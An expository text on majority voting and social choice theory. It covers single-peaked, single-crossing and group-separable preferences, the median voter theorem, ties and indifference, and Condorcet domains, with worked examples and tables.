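In every case of the proof, the social order places b above at least one of a and c, so the middle alternative of any three is never last. The social order is therefore single-peaked on the same axis as the voters' orders. Puppe and Slinko (2018), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, call a set of orders "closed" if, like the set of all orders single-peaked on a given axis, it contains the majority relation of every odd profile drawn from it. So if an odd number of committees, each with an odd number of members, send their majority rankings to a council, the council's majority relation will also be transitive, although it may differ from the result of a direct vote by all the members.

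The proof applies to one profile at a time, so the axis can change from profile to profile. Barberà and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of single-peaked domain. In the narrower kind, all profiles are single-peaked on the same axis, so each voter's order must be one of the same 2^(m−1). In the wider kind, each profile only has to be single-peaked on some axis, so a voter may have any order, but not every combination of orders can occur. With an odd number of voters, majority decision produces an ordering for every profile in either kind of domain.

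### An example with four budgets

Suppose three committee members must choose a budget of 1, 2, 3 or 4 million. Their orders are 2 3 4 1, 3 2 1 4 and 2 1 3 4, three of the eight single-peaked orders. The table shows which budget each member prefers in each of the six pairwise votes.

| Pair | Voter 1 (2 3 4 1) | Voter 2 (3 2 1 4) | Voter 3 (2 1 3 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 wins, 3 to 0 |
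| 1 against 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 wins, 2 to 1 |
| 1 against 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 wins, 2 to 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 wins, 2 to 1 |
| 2 against 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 wins, 3 to 0 |
| 3 against 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 wins, 3 to 0 |

Budget 2 wins all three of its votes, budget 3 wins two, budget 1 wins one and budget 4 wins none. The social order is therefore 2, 3, 1, 4.

This table shows the cases of the proof. Among budgets 2, 3 and 4, voters 1 and 3 both have the order 2 3 4, so the majority order is the same. Among budgets 1, 3 and 4, the voters' orders are 3 4 1, 3 1 4 and 1 3 4. Only one voter prefers 1 to 3 and nobody prefers 4 to 3, so 3 comes first, and the vote between 1 and 4 determines the order of the other two.

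The social order 2 3 1 4 is single-peaked, as it must be, but no voter holds it. Each voter is outvoted on exactly one pair of budgets: voter 1 on 1 and 4, voter 2 on 2 and 3, and voter 3 on 1 and 3. A different majority decides each of these pairs, so we cannot in general find the majority ranking by looking for one representative voter.

Such a member always exists if preferences are single-crossing, meaning that the orders can be lined up so that, for each pair of alternatives, all the orders that rank one higher come before all those that rank the other higher. If the number of voters is odd, the voter in the middle of this line is on the winning side of every vote. The three budget voters cannot be lined up like this, because whichever voter is in the middle, the other two agree on some pair that the middle voter ranks the other way. Puppe and Slinko prove that, apart from some special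 sets of exactly four orders, only single-crossing sets guarantee that some voter holds the majority ranking whenever the number of voters is odd.

### The median voter theorem

When voters have single-peaked preferences, we can find the winner from their peaks alone. Suppose again that the number n of voters is odd, and list their peaks from left to right, counting each peak once for every voter who has it. The median peak is number (n + 1)/2 on the list. By the median voter theorem, it beats every other alternative in a pairwise vote.

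To prove this, let p be the median peak and let x be any alternative to its left. At least (n + 1)/2 voters have their peak at p or further right. For each of them, p is either the peak or lies between x and the peak, so they all prefer p to x. They are more than half the voters, so p beats x. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers the alternatives to the right of p.

In the budget example, the peaks are 2, 2 and 3. The median is 2, and that budget wins all its pairwise votes. Voters 1 and 3 both have this peak, but neither has the social order 2 3 1 4. The median voter's favourite comes first in the social order, but the rest of the order can differ from the median voter's ranking.

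The majority relation can fail to be an ordering even when one alternative beats all the others. Suppose three voters have the orders w x y z, w y z x and w z x y. Everyone ranks w first, so w beats every other alternative, but x, y and z form a Condorcet cycle below it. A committee that only has to choose one option could adopt w, but a social welfare function must rank all four, which majority decision fails to do here.

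The winner depends only on the voters' peaks, while the rest of the social ranking depends on how the voters compare the other alternatives. If voter 1 in the budget example changed their ranking from 2 3 4 1 to 2 1 3 4, the peaks would stay the same and budget 2 would still win. But two of the three voters would then have the ranking 2 1 3 4, so it would become the social ranking, and budget 1 would move from third place to second.

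Even so, we can obtain the whole ordering by applying the median voter theorem repeatedly. If we remove the winner from everyone's ranking, the remaining orders are still single-peaked on what is left of the axis, since no voter ranks the middle one of any three remaining alternatives last. The new median peak therefore beats all the others that remain and takes second place, and we can continue until none are left. In the budget example, removing budget 2 leaves the orders 3 4 1, 3 1 4 and 1 3 4. Their peaks are 3, 3 and 1, with a median of 3. Removing budget 3 leaves 4 1, 1 4 and 1 4, with a median peak of 1, so the order is again 2 3 1 4. This gives a second proof of transitivity, because each alternative beats all those we remove after it.

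The median is also hard to manipulate. Suppose a committee asks members only for their peaks and adopts the median. A member whose peak is to the right of the median cannot pull the outcome further right by exaggerating, because her reported peak is already on that side. She can change the outcome only by reporting a peak to the left of the median, which can only move it away from her own peak. Barberà and colleagues note that groups of voters cannot manipulate the outcome to their advantage either, provided that all profiles share the same axis. Everyone who would gain from a move to the right already has a peak to the right of the median, so they cannot cause that move by misreporting their peaks.

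Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's result does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. Voters who care about both taxes and immigration, for example, may have favourite positions on each issue even though no position beats all others. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite position is unbeatable if a challenger needs a majority of 64 per cent. This changes the voting rule and does not make simple majority decision transitive.

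### What Black and Arrow each proved

Black presented his theorem in 1948 as a result about committees. According to *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), he was looking for "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority". He expected preferences to be single-peaked in some important practical problems, including choosing a numerical quantity such as the legal school-leaving age. His main theorem was that the committee will adopt the median motion, with the chair's vote breaking any tie when the number of members is even.

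Later writers describe this result differently. Caplin and Nalebuff credit Black with proving that a majority winner exists, while the Stanford Encyclopedia also credits him with showing that majority decision yields an ordering when the number of voters is odd. Vlek lists transitivity among the consequences Black drew from his analysis, which supports both descriptions. But Black was mainly concerned with the winner. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, Black (1991) later explained that his theory was meant to select the option that stands highest "on average" in the members' rankings. Because there is more than one kind of average, he accepted more than one procedure for committees.

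Arrow needed a whole social ordering, not only a winner. In his 1950 article he called majority voting unsatisfactory unless a prior assumption excluded the preferences that keep it from producing an ordering. Single-peakedness is such an assumption. In his 1951 book he proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, majority decision is a social welfare function that satisfies all his conditions except unrestricted domain. This result is now known as his possibility theorem.

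The proof above shows that majority decision yields an ordering, and majority decision satisfies weak Pareto and IIA on any domain. Non-dictatorship requires the domain to contain sufficiently varied profiles. If there are at least three voters, and each may hold any of the single-peaked orders, we can give one voter the order 1 2 3 4 and all the others 4 3 2 1. The first voter then loses every pairwise vote. Since we can choose any voter for this role, nobody is a dictator.

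Barberà and colleagues explain that Arrow presented the theorem as a case where similar attitudes make social judgments possible. Voters arrange the alternatives along the same line but can differ on which one they like best. Arrow discussed the theorem alongside what he called the idealist position, associated with Rousseau and Kant, in which people share the same view of what society should do. Single-peakedness requires much less agreement, since two voters can disagree about every pair of alternatives.

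Arrow's version also allows voters some indifference. He required that if y lies between x and z on the axis, and a voter finds x at least as good as y, then the voter strictly prefers y to z. This permits a tie between two alternatives on opposite sides of the peak, or between two neighbours that are jointly best. It excludes ties among three alternatives and ties between two alternatives on the same side of the peak.

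The earlier proof needs only a small change to cover these ties. Take a, b and c from left to right again, and suppose that a ranks at least as high as b socially. Then at least as many voters find a at least as good as b as strictly prefer b to a. These two groups together contain all the voters, and the total is odd, so the first group is more than half. By Arrow's condition, everyone in it strictly prefers b to c, and therefore also a to c. Socially, both a and b are then strictly above c, which gives a weak order whether or not a and b tie. If c ranks at least as high as b, the same argument puts b and c strictly above a. If neither a nor c ranks as high as b, then b is strictly above both, and any result between a and c gives a weak order.

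This argument requires an odd number of voters, but the number who have a strict preference about a particular pair may be even, so the social ordering can contain ties. However, Arrow's condition excludes a voter who finds a, b and c all equally good. Such a voter does not affect any of the votes between them, so a committee of three with one such member decides among these alternatives as if it had only two members.

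## Ties, even numbers of voters and indifference

With two voters, single-peaked preferences do not guarantee an ordering. Suppose the axis runs a, b, c and the voters' orders are b a c and c b a. Both voters prefer b to a, but they disagree about the other two pairs.

| Pair | Voter 1 (b a c) | Voter 2 (c b a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | b | b | b wins, 2 to 0 |
| b against c | b | c | tie |
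| a against c | a | c | tie |

Both a and b are level with c but not with each other, so the relation is quasi-transitive but not transitive. (The profile z x y, y z x, the earlier example of such a relation, is this one with different letters.)

### Which ties cause the failure

With most ties, majority decision still yields an ordering. To find the exceptions, consider an even number n of voters whose strict orders are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. The possible orders are again a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a. The proof for an odd number of voters still works unless exactly half the voters have a b c or exactly half have c b a. Outside these two cases, the only possible tie is between a and c, with b above both, which gives a weak order.

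- If exactly half have a b c and the other half c b a, all three alternatives tie, which is also a weak order.
- If exactly half have a b c and fewer than half have c b a, then a ties with b, and b is strictly above c. Transitivity now requires a to be strictly above c. The voters with a b c supply only half the votes for that, so at least one other voter must prefer a to c, and the only order left for such a voter is b a c. If nobody has it, a ties with c and transitivity fails.

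The last case has a mirror image, with a and c exchanged. So the majority relation on a, b and c is intransitive in exactly two cases. In the first, half the voters rank a b c and the rest rank b c a or c b a, with at least one b c a. In the second, half rank c b a and the rest rank b a c or a b c, with at least one b a c. Only one pair has a strict result in each case, so the strict part of the relation is transitive for any number of voters.

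If each voter independently has any of the four orders with equal probability, all 4ⁿ profiles are equally likely. We can choose the half who rank a b c in C(n, n/2) ways. Each of the other n/2 voters has b c a or c b a, which gives 2^(n/2) − 1 combinations once we exclude the one in which they all have c b a. Doubling the product to include the mirror image and dividing by 4ⁿ gives a probability of 2·C(n, n/2)·(2^(n/2) − 1)/4ⁿ.

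| Number of voters | Chance that the majority relation is intransitive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 14.1% |
| 6 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

The chance that a tie prevents an ordering roughly halves with every two voters we add, although ties remain common. Among ten such voters, a and c tie 24.6 per cent of the time, but b usually beats both of them, and the majority relation is then still an ordering.

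These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all four orders are equally likely. If voters have only the orders a b c and b c a, each with probability one half, the majority relation is intransitive whenever they split evenly. The chance of this is 24.6 per cent for ten voters and 8 per cent for a hundred. Adding alternatives also makes failure more likely. If two voters each have one of the eight single-peaked orders of four alternatives, the majority relation is intransitive for 30 of the 64 possible profiles, or 47 per cent.

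With an even number of voters, majority decision can fail to yield an ordering whenever the set of allowed orders contains both a b c and b c a. Jain shows that extremal restriction is the exact condition that prevents this. The full set of single-peaked orders does not meet it.

### Concerned voters

Voters who find three alternatives equally good do not affect the votes between them, so Sen counted only "concerned" voters, those who are not indifferent among all three. His theorem requires the number of concerned voters, rather than the total number of voters, to be odd for every three alternatives.

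As Mintz-Woo (2009) explains in *“A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions” by Amartya K. Sen*, the difference exposes a mistake in Black's later work. Black's 1948 article excluded complete indifference. His 1958 book allowed it, but still required only that the total number of voters be odd. The counterexample has three voters. One ranks b a c, another ranks a c b, and the third is indifferent among all three alternatives. The first two voters' preferences are single-peaked on the axis b, a, c. They agree that a is better than c and disagree about the other pairs, so b ties with both a and c while a is strictly above c. The third voter makes the total odd but breaks neither tie. Conversely, majority decision by a committee of four yields an ordering of any three alternatives among which exactly one member is indifferent, provided the other three members' preferences are single-peaked.

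To see where the proof needs an odd number, suppose that x R y and y R z. Give each voter 1 point for preferring x to y and 1 for preferring y to z, −1 for each opposite preference, and 0 for each indifference. Since x R y and y R z, all the voters' points add up to zero or more. A voter who ranks y strictly above or strictly below both x and z has a total of 0. A concerned voter whose own ranking is x R y R z has a positive total, and one whose ranking is z R y R x has a negative total.

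Suppose that no concerned voter has the ranking x R y R z. Then nobody has a positive total, so nobody can have a negative one, and every concerned voter ranks y strictly above both other alternatives or strictly below both. Since x R y, at least as many of them rank y at the bottom as at the top, and since y R z, at least as many rank it at the top as at the bottom. The two groups are therefore equal in size, and the number of concerned voters is even.

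If the number of concerned voters is odd, x R y and y R z require at least one of them to have the ranking x R y R z. Suppose the majority relation is intransitive, with x R y, y R z and z P x. Applying the same result to each pair of consecutive steps in this cycle gives three concerned voters with the rankings x R y R z, y R z R x and z R x R y. Each alternative is last, or tied for last, for one of these voters. This is impossible if preferences are single-peaked in Arrow's sense, because no concerned voter then ranks the alternative that lies between the other two in the underlying order last or tied for last. The three voters also put each alternative first once and in the middle once, which is why Sen could extend the theorem beyond single-peaked preferences.

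A committee cannot meet Sen's requirement just by choosing its size, because the number of concerned voters can differ from one set of three alternatives to another. Suppose that three voters all rank w first. Below w, one ranks y x z, another ranks z y x, and the third is indifferent among x, y and z. All three voters are concerned about any three alternatives that include w, but only two are concerned about x, y and z, so the two-voter failure reappears for those three.

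### Flat stretches

Partial indifference can do more damage than complete indifference. Someone who wants the largest of three budgets may think the other two equally inadequate. Arrow's definition excludes such preferences, but they are weakly single-peaked, meaning that moving away from the peak never leads to a better alternative, though it may lead to an equally good one.

Suppose five voters have weakly single-peaked preferences on the axis a, b, c. Two prefer a to b and b to c, one prefers b to c and c to a, and two rank c first and are indifferent between a and b.

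| Pair | Two voters (a b c) | One voter (b c a) | Two voters (c first, a and b level) | Weak majority relation | Absolute majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | indifferent | a wins, 2 to 1 | tie |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins, 3 to 2 | b wins |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins, 3 to 2 | c wins |

Weak majority decision produces a full Condorcet cycle, even though the number of voters is odd and all of them are concerned. The proof above does not apply because two voters rank the middle alternative, b, level with the last. If those two preferred b to a, even slightly, their order would be c b a, and the majority relation would be b c a.

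Five is the smallest number of voters that can produce such a cycle. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The opposite cycle is the mirror image. Every voter who prefers a to b has a peak at a, and so also prefers a to c. If there were only one such voter, nobody could prefer b to a, because a beats b. All the others would then be indifferent between a and b, and would vote the same way on a against c as on b against c. Since the one voter who prefers a to b also prefers a to c, a would do at least as well against c as b does. But b beats c, so c could not beat a. At least two voters must therefore prefer a to both b and c, and c needs at least three others to beat a, so there must be at least five voters.

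The absolute majority relation avoids the cycle, because two votes out of five are not enough for a to beat b. The relation is acyclic, but even its strict part is not transitive, because b is above c and c is above a, yet a and b tie. Puppe likewise notes that when single-peaked preferences may contain ties, social indifference can be intransitive even with an odd number of voters.

The absolute relation is always acyclic, however, when preferences are weakly single-peaked. Duggan credits this result to Austen-Smith and Banks (1999) and derives it from a more general one. For a short proof, let p be a median of the voters' peaks within any finite set of alternatives, choosing one peak for any voter who has several. At least half the voters have their peak at p or further right, and none of them strictly prefers any alternative left of p to p. So no alternative on the left can beat p by an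 absolute majority, and by the same argument neither can any on the right. Every finite set therefore contains an unbeaten alternative, which rules out strict cycles, since each alternative in a cycle loses to another in it. In the five-voter example the median peak is b, which is unbeaten under the absolute relation but loses to a under weak majority decision.

Duggan's general results depend on whether winning groups overlap. Any two groups that each contain more than half the voters share a member, so if x beats y and y beats z by absolute majorities, some voter ranks x above y and y above z. Under weak majority decision, there may be no such voter when voters can be indifferent. In the five-voter cycle, c beats a and a beats b, but nobody strictly prefers c to a and a to b.

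The result in each row of the table holds if, for every three alternatives and every way of labelling them x, y and z, the profile lacks at least one of the rankings in the first column.

| Rankings that must not all occur | Number of voters | Majority relation | Guaranteed consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| x R y R z, y R z R x, z R x R y | odd | weak or absolute | transitive |
| x R y R z, y R z R x, z R x R y | any | weak or absolute | quasi-transitive |
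| x R y R z, y R z P x, z P x R y | odd | absolute | transitive |
| x P y P z, y P z R x, z R x P y | any | absolute | quasi-transitive |

The first two rows also exclude any voter who is indifferent among three alternatives, since such a voter has all three rankings at once. The last two rows exclude fewer profiles, but they apply only to the absolute relation. Duggan shows why this limit matters with an example of seven voters. Three rank a above b above c, two rank c first and tie a and b, and two tie b and c above a. This profile does not contain the rankings in the last row, so the absolute relation is quasi-transitive, with c above a and the other pairs tied. But weak majority decision again produces a cycle, since a beats b and b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3.

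*Indifferences and Domain Restrictions* (2007) argues that indifference can preserve a result proved for strict orders, destroy it, or create domains on which a rule works better. For example, suppose that each voter divides the alternatives into good and bad and is indifferent within each class. The lead of x over y is the number of voters who find x good minus the number who find y good. Majority decision therefore ranks the alternatives by how many voters find each one good, so it is transitive for any number of voters, and the alternatives need not be arranged along an axis.

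### An odd electorate or an extra ballot

The simplest way to avoid ties is to require an odd number of voters, as Elsholtz and List do. This works when every voter has a strict order. A committee can have an odd number of members, but one may be absent or have no preference among some of the options. In a general election, nobody controls how many people vote. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* calls an odd number of voters an unappealing assumption because it "presumably holds only half the time".

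A group with an even number of voters can instead add one fixed ballot. If the ballot is a strict order that is single-peaked on the voters' axis, the enlarged profile has an odd number of single-peaked orders, so the result is an ordering. When no voter is indifferent, the fixed ballot only breaks ties, because any lead before it is added is at least two votes. Adding such a ballot to the profile b a c, c b a gives the following results.

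| Fixed ballot | Social relation |
|---|---|
| a b c | b a c |
| b a c | b a c |
| b c a | b c a |
| c b a | c b a |
| a c b | cycle: b beats a, a beats c, c beats b |

Whichever fixed ballot is used, b stays above a, as both voters want. The ballot alone decides the pairs on which they disagree, which violates neutrality. With the ballot a b c, for instance, b beats c, and would still do so if both voters reversed their preferences between the two. The rule still treats the voters alike. It also satisfies IIA, because the result for a pair depends only on how the voters rank that pair and on the fixed ballot. Someone who thinks the status quo should win ties may welcome the bias.

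The last row of the table shows why the group must know the axis before it chooses the ballot. The order a c b is not single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, and adding it turns two ties into a Condorcet cycle. If the axis can change from one profile to the next, every fixed ballot fails on some profile, because the alternative it ranks last among some three may be the middle one on the axis.

An extra ballot can also create a failure where there was none. Suppose one voter ranks b a c and the other is indifferent among all three. The majority relation is b a c, but adding the fixed ballot c b a brings back the two-voter failure. Counting each voter's ballot twice and the fixed ballot once prevents this. The number of concerned ballots is then odd for every three alternatives, and the fixed ballot can break a tie but cannot cancel a one-voter lead.

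Black's proposal that the chair break ties is equivalent to counting the chair's ballot twice. Since the chair is one of the voters, the extra ballot is single-peaked on whatever axis the voters share, so nobody needs to know the axis in advance. The rule is neutral but not anonymous, and in a committee of two it makes the chair a dictator. These repairs belong to a larger family of rules that add ballots to the voters' own.

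### Treating exact ties as exceptional

Another response is to keep majority decision unchanged and disregard the profiles on which ties make it intransitive. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin 1998) gives the example of an electorate in which half the voters rank x y z and the other half y z x. It calls the resulting intransitivity "a knife-edge phenomenon", because it requires exact ties on two pairs.

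To make this precise, they replace the finite electorate with a continuum of voters, one for each point between 0 and 1. Let q(x, y) be the fraction of voters who prefer x to y. A rule is generically transitive on a domain if there is a finite set S of fractions, the exceptional set, such that the social relation is transitive for every profile in which no q(x, y) belongs to S. Majority decision is generically transitive on a single-peaked domain, with S = {1/2}. Without exact ties, x R y means that more than half the voters prefer x to y, and the proof for an odd number of voters applies unchanged.

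The 2008 version of their work requires a single winner instead of transitivity, but excludes exact ties in the same way. It adds that a large finite electorate could replace the continuum of voters if the property were required to hold for a sufficiently high proportion of profiles.

Disregarding ties seems reasonable for a large electorate whose members form their preferences independently, because the probabilities above fall quickly. It is less convincing for a committee of four, or for a parliament with two disciplined parties of equal size. If ties are disregarded, majority decision is, strictly speaking, a social welfare function only on profiles without exact ties.

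Generic transitivity does not solve the problem of flat stretches either, because the five-voter cycle does not depend on exact ties between alternatives. In a continuum of voters with the same proportions, a leads b by 40 per cent to 20, b leads c by 60 to 40, and c leads a by 60 to 40. Small changes in these proportions leave the cycle intact, so excluding a finite exceptional set cannot remove it. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that voters have strict orders, partly because indifference makes the technical arguments "a great deal messier".

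### Accepting quasi-transitivity

Jain points out that one can regard transitivity as unnecessarily strong if a group only needs to choose a best alternative from a finite set. Quasi-transitivity is enough for that, and majority decision satisfies it for any number of voters with strict single-peaked preferences, without a fixed ballot or a continuum.

If n is even and the voters' peaks are listed from left to right, the best alternatives are the two middle peaks, numbers n/2 and n/2 + 1, and everything between them. Each of these beats or ties any alternative to its left, because at least the n/2 voters whose peaks are in the right half of the list prefer it. An alternative to the left of both middle peaks loses to the nearer one, because at least n/2 + 1 voters have their peak there or further right. Both arguments also hold with left and right swapped. In the two-voter example the peaks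 are b and c, so both are best and a is not.

Complete indifference does not affect this repair. As Duggan reports, Sen proved in 1969 that under value restriction, a condition that includes Arrow's version of single-peakedness, the strict part of the weak majority relation is transitive even if the number of concerned voters is even. Flat stretches, however, can produce strict cycles. *Free triples, large indifference classes and majority rule* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for majority decision to be quasi-transitive when voters cannot distinguish between some alternatives.

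Even when the social relation is quasi-transitive, the group's choices can be less consistent than choices based on a ranking. In the two-voter example, a and c tie when they are the only options. When b is added, c is still among the best alternatives but a is not. This cannot happen if the social relation is a weak order, because two tied alternatives are then either both among the best or both not.

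## Exactly which sets of preferences make majority decision transitive

Single-peaked preferences guarantee a majority ordering when the number of voters is odd, but they are not necessary. Suppose three voters have the orders a b c, c a b and c b a. Each alternative comes last once, so the orders are not single-peaked on any axis, yet the majority relation is the strict order c a b.

Suppose each of an odd number of voters may choose any order from a given set of strict orders. The set is a Condorcet domain if the majority relation is transitive whatever they choose. A set is a Condorcet domain if and only if it contains no Condorcet triple, meaning three orders that rank some alternatives a, b and c as a b c, b c a and c a b.

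### Why it is enough to exclude one pattern

Suppose the majority relation for some odd profile is not transitive. Then, as before, there are alternatives a, b and c such that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. More than half the voters prefer a to b, and more than half prefer b to c, so some voter belongs to both groups and has the order a b c. Similarly, the majorities for b over c and for c over a share a voter with the order b c a, and the majorities for c over a and for a over b share a voter with the order c a b. The set therefore contains a Condorcet triple.

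Conversely, suppose that the set contains such a triple, and write the odd number of voters as 2s + 3. Let s + 1 voters have the order a b c, another s + 1 have b c a, and the last one have c a b. Then a beats b by s + 2 votes to s + 1, b beats c by 2s + 2 to 1, and c beats a by s + 2 to s + 1. So a Condorcet triple can produce a cycle for every odd number of voters of three or more. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove both directions for domains in which every voter chooses from the same set of orders.

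The first half of the proof also gives quasi-transitivity for an even number of voters. If a beats b and b beats c but a does not beat c, at least half the voters prefer c to a. This group shares a member with each of the two majorities, so the same three orders appear. Puppe and Slinko list several such properties that are equivalent. In particular, a set of strict orders that never produces a strict majority cycle also gives a transitive relation whenever the number of voters is odd, so requiring only acyclicity admits no further domains.

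A single profile can contain a Condorcet triple and still have a majority ordering. If three voters have the order a b c, one has b c a and one has c a b, the majority relation is a b c. Elsholtz and List give the exact condition for a profile, which depends on how many voters hold each order. First cancel voters with opposite orders, and let

- A be the number with a b c minus the number with c b a,
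- B be the number with b c a minus the number with a c b,
- C be the number with c a b minus the number with b a c.

The lead of a over b is then A + C − B, the lead of b over c is A + B − C, and the lead of c over a is B + C − A. All three are positive, giving a cycle, exactly when each of A, B and C is smaller than the sum of the other two, that is, when they could be the side lengths of a triangle. In the example they are 3, 1 and 1, which fail this condition because 3 is greater than 1 + 1. The opposite cycle occurs when −A, −B and −C meet the same condition.

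Elsholtz and List call a condition "simple" if it depends only on which orders occur, and they doubt that anyone will find an appealing simple condition more general than Sen's. No simple condition more general than Sen's can guarantee transitivity for electorates of every odd size. If a profile contains a Condorcet triple, we can produce a cycle with the same orders by giving each of the triple's three orders the same large number of voters and every other order just one voter.

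### Value restriction

Three alternatives have six strict orders, which form two Condorcet triples. One consists of a b c, b c a and c a b, and the other of a c b, c b a and b a c. To be safe, a set of orders must lack at least one order from each triple. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to choose the two missing orders, and each choice keeps one alternative out of one position.

| Missing orders | a c b | c b a | b a c |
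|---|---|---|---|
| **a b c** | a never first | b never in the middle | c never last |
| **b c a** | c never in the middle | a never last | b never first |
| **c a b** | b never last | c never first | a never in the middle |

Each Condorcet triple has exactly one order that puts a given alternative in a given position, and two orders from different triples agree in exactly one position. Each pair of orders, one from each triple, therefore corresponds to exactly one alternative and position. For example, a b c and a c b are the only orders that put a first, so if both are missing, a never comes first.

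Sen's condition of value restriction requires every three alternatives to include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last. For strict orders, this is equivalent to the absence of a Condorcet triple, a condition that Puppe and Slinko trace to Ward's work in 1965. Voters in a Condorcet domain can therefore have at most four of the six possible orders of any three alternatives.

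Zhou and Markström (2025), in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*, describe domains by listing one such "never condition" for every three alternatives. The list may combine different kinds of condition, but some combinations rule out every order. Zhou and Markström note that deciding whether a given list allows any order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large lists.

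The older conditions each use one kind of entry in the table. If the middle alternative on a common axis is never last, preferences are single-peaked. If it is never first, they are single-caved, meaning each voter has a worst point on the axis and likes alternatives more the further they are from it. Elkind and colleagues give the example of residents who want a polluting factory as far from their homes as possible. Reversing every ballot makes such preferences single-peaked and reverses the majority relation, so the majority relation is also transitive here when the number of voters is odd. Each resident's favourite site is at one end of the axis, and the majority's favourite is also at an end.

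Most Condorcet domains combine several kinds of condition. In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) examined all the maximal ones for six alternatives, meaning those to which no order can be added. There are 256,895 of them if domains that differ only in the names of the alternatives are counted as one. Of these, 40 use only never-last conditions, another 40 only never-first conditions, and 12 only never-middle conditions.

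### Single-crossing preferences

Preferences are single-crossing if the voters, rather than the alternatives, can be lined up so that the preference between any two alternatives changes at most once along the line. Elkind and colleagues mention income taxation, with voters lined up by income. If a voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone poorer plausibly does too, because they gain more from redistribution.

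The three orders at the start of this section, a b c, c a b and c b a, are single-crossing in that sequence. Between the first and second voters, c moves above both a and b, and between the second and third, a and b swap. The majority relation is the second voter's order, c a b.

When the number of voters is odd, the social ranking is always the same as the middle voter's. Suppose the middle voter prefers a to b. The voters who share this preference form an unbroken stretch that includes at least one end of the line. Since the stretch also includes the middle voter, it contains more than half of the voters, so a beats b. The same is true for every pair. When the number of voters is even, there are two middle voters. One alternative beats another if both middle voters prefer it, and the alternatives tie if the middle voters disagree.

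The single-crossing condition that gives a representative voter also limits how many different orders the voters can have. Each time the order changes along the line of voters, at least one pair of alternatives switches places, and no pair can switch twice. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a single-crossing set contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different orders. For ten alternatives the maximum is 46, compared with 512 single-peaked orders on one axis.

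### Group-separable preferences

Suppose a club must choose among two seaside towns, a and b, and two mountain towns, c and d. Each member ranks both seaside towns above both mountain towns or the reverse, and may rank the two towns within each pair either way. This allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orders. Any of the four towns can come last, so the set is not single-peaked.

Any member who prefers a to c also prefers a to d, b to c and b to d, so the four votes between a seaside town and a mountain town all have the same result. In effect the club votes once on sea or mountains, once on a or b, and once on c or d. With an odd number of members, the three results always combine into an order.

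Preferences are group-separable if we can split every set of two or more alternatives into two groups such that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. Among any three alternatives, no voter ranks the one split off from the other two in the middle. If we keep splitting the groups until each contains one alternative, we get a tree with m − 1 branchings, where m is the number of alternatives. A voter chooses which side comes first at each branching, so there are 2^(m−1) possible orders, the same as the number of single-peaked orders on a given axis. This structure suits alternatives with features in a clear order of importance, such as the type of holiday first and the particular town second.

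A never-middle condition for every three alternatives is not quite enough to guarantee such a tree. Faliszewski and colleagues found 12 maximal domains with only never-middle conditions, six of which are group-separable.

### Extremal restriction and even numbers of voters

None of these conditions guarantees full transitivity when the number of voters is even. If two club members have the orders a b c d and c d a b, both prefer a to b, but c ties with both a and b. To prevent this we need a stronger condition, extremal restriction, which Sen and Pattanaik (1969) introduced in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*. Under this condition, if some voter ranks x strictly above y and y strictly above z, then every voter who prefers z to x must rank z strictly above y and y strictly above x. This must hold for every three alternatives, however we label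 them x, y and z.

For strict orders, this means that if one voter has the order a b c, no other voter can have b c a or c a b, because both put c above a and neither is the exact reverse of a b c. The set may therefore contain at most one order from each of the two Condorcet triples, whereas it may contain two from each if the number of voters is odd.

Voters who meet this condition can have, between them, only two of the six possible orders of any three alternatives. For example, they might all prefer 1 and 2 to 3 and 4 and disagree only about the order within each pair. This allows four orders of the four alternatives, compared with eight for single-peaked or group-separable preferences.

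Extremal restriction allows much more variety when voters can be indifferent. The good-or-bad preferences described earlier, known as dichotomous preferences, always satisfy it because no voter ranks alternatives on three levels. Suppose one voter finds only a good, a second finds a and b good, a third only b, and a fourth a and c. Then a has three supporters, b two and c one. Majority decision ranks a first, b second and c third, since a beats b by 2 to 1, b beats c by 2 to 1 and a beats c by 2 to 0.

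To prove that extremal restriction always gives a weak order, take any three alternatives and consider three cases.

- If no voter has three levels among them, preferences on these three are dichotomous, apart from voters who are indifferent among all of them, and we already know that the majority relation is then a weak order.
- Suppose that some voter ranks x y z strictly and nobody prefers z to x. Then x is socially strictly above z, so transitivity can fail only if z R y and y R x. Give each voter 1 point for preferring z to y and 1 for preferring y to x, −1 for each opposite preference and 0 for each indifference. Nobody who finds x at least as good as z has a positive total, and the voter with x y z has −2. The sum is negative, so z R y and y R x cannot both hold.
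- Suppose that some voter ranks x y z strictly and another prefers z to x. Extremal restriction gives the second voter the order z y x. Applying it to both orders, we find that everyone has x y z or z y x, or is indifferent between x and z. Let d be the number with x y z minus the number with z y x. Among those indifferent between x and z, let e be the number who rank y above both minus the number who rank it below both. The lead of x over y is d − e, the lead of y over z is e + d, and the lead of x over z is d. The majority relation therefore ranks x, y and z as if their scores were d, e and −d.

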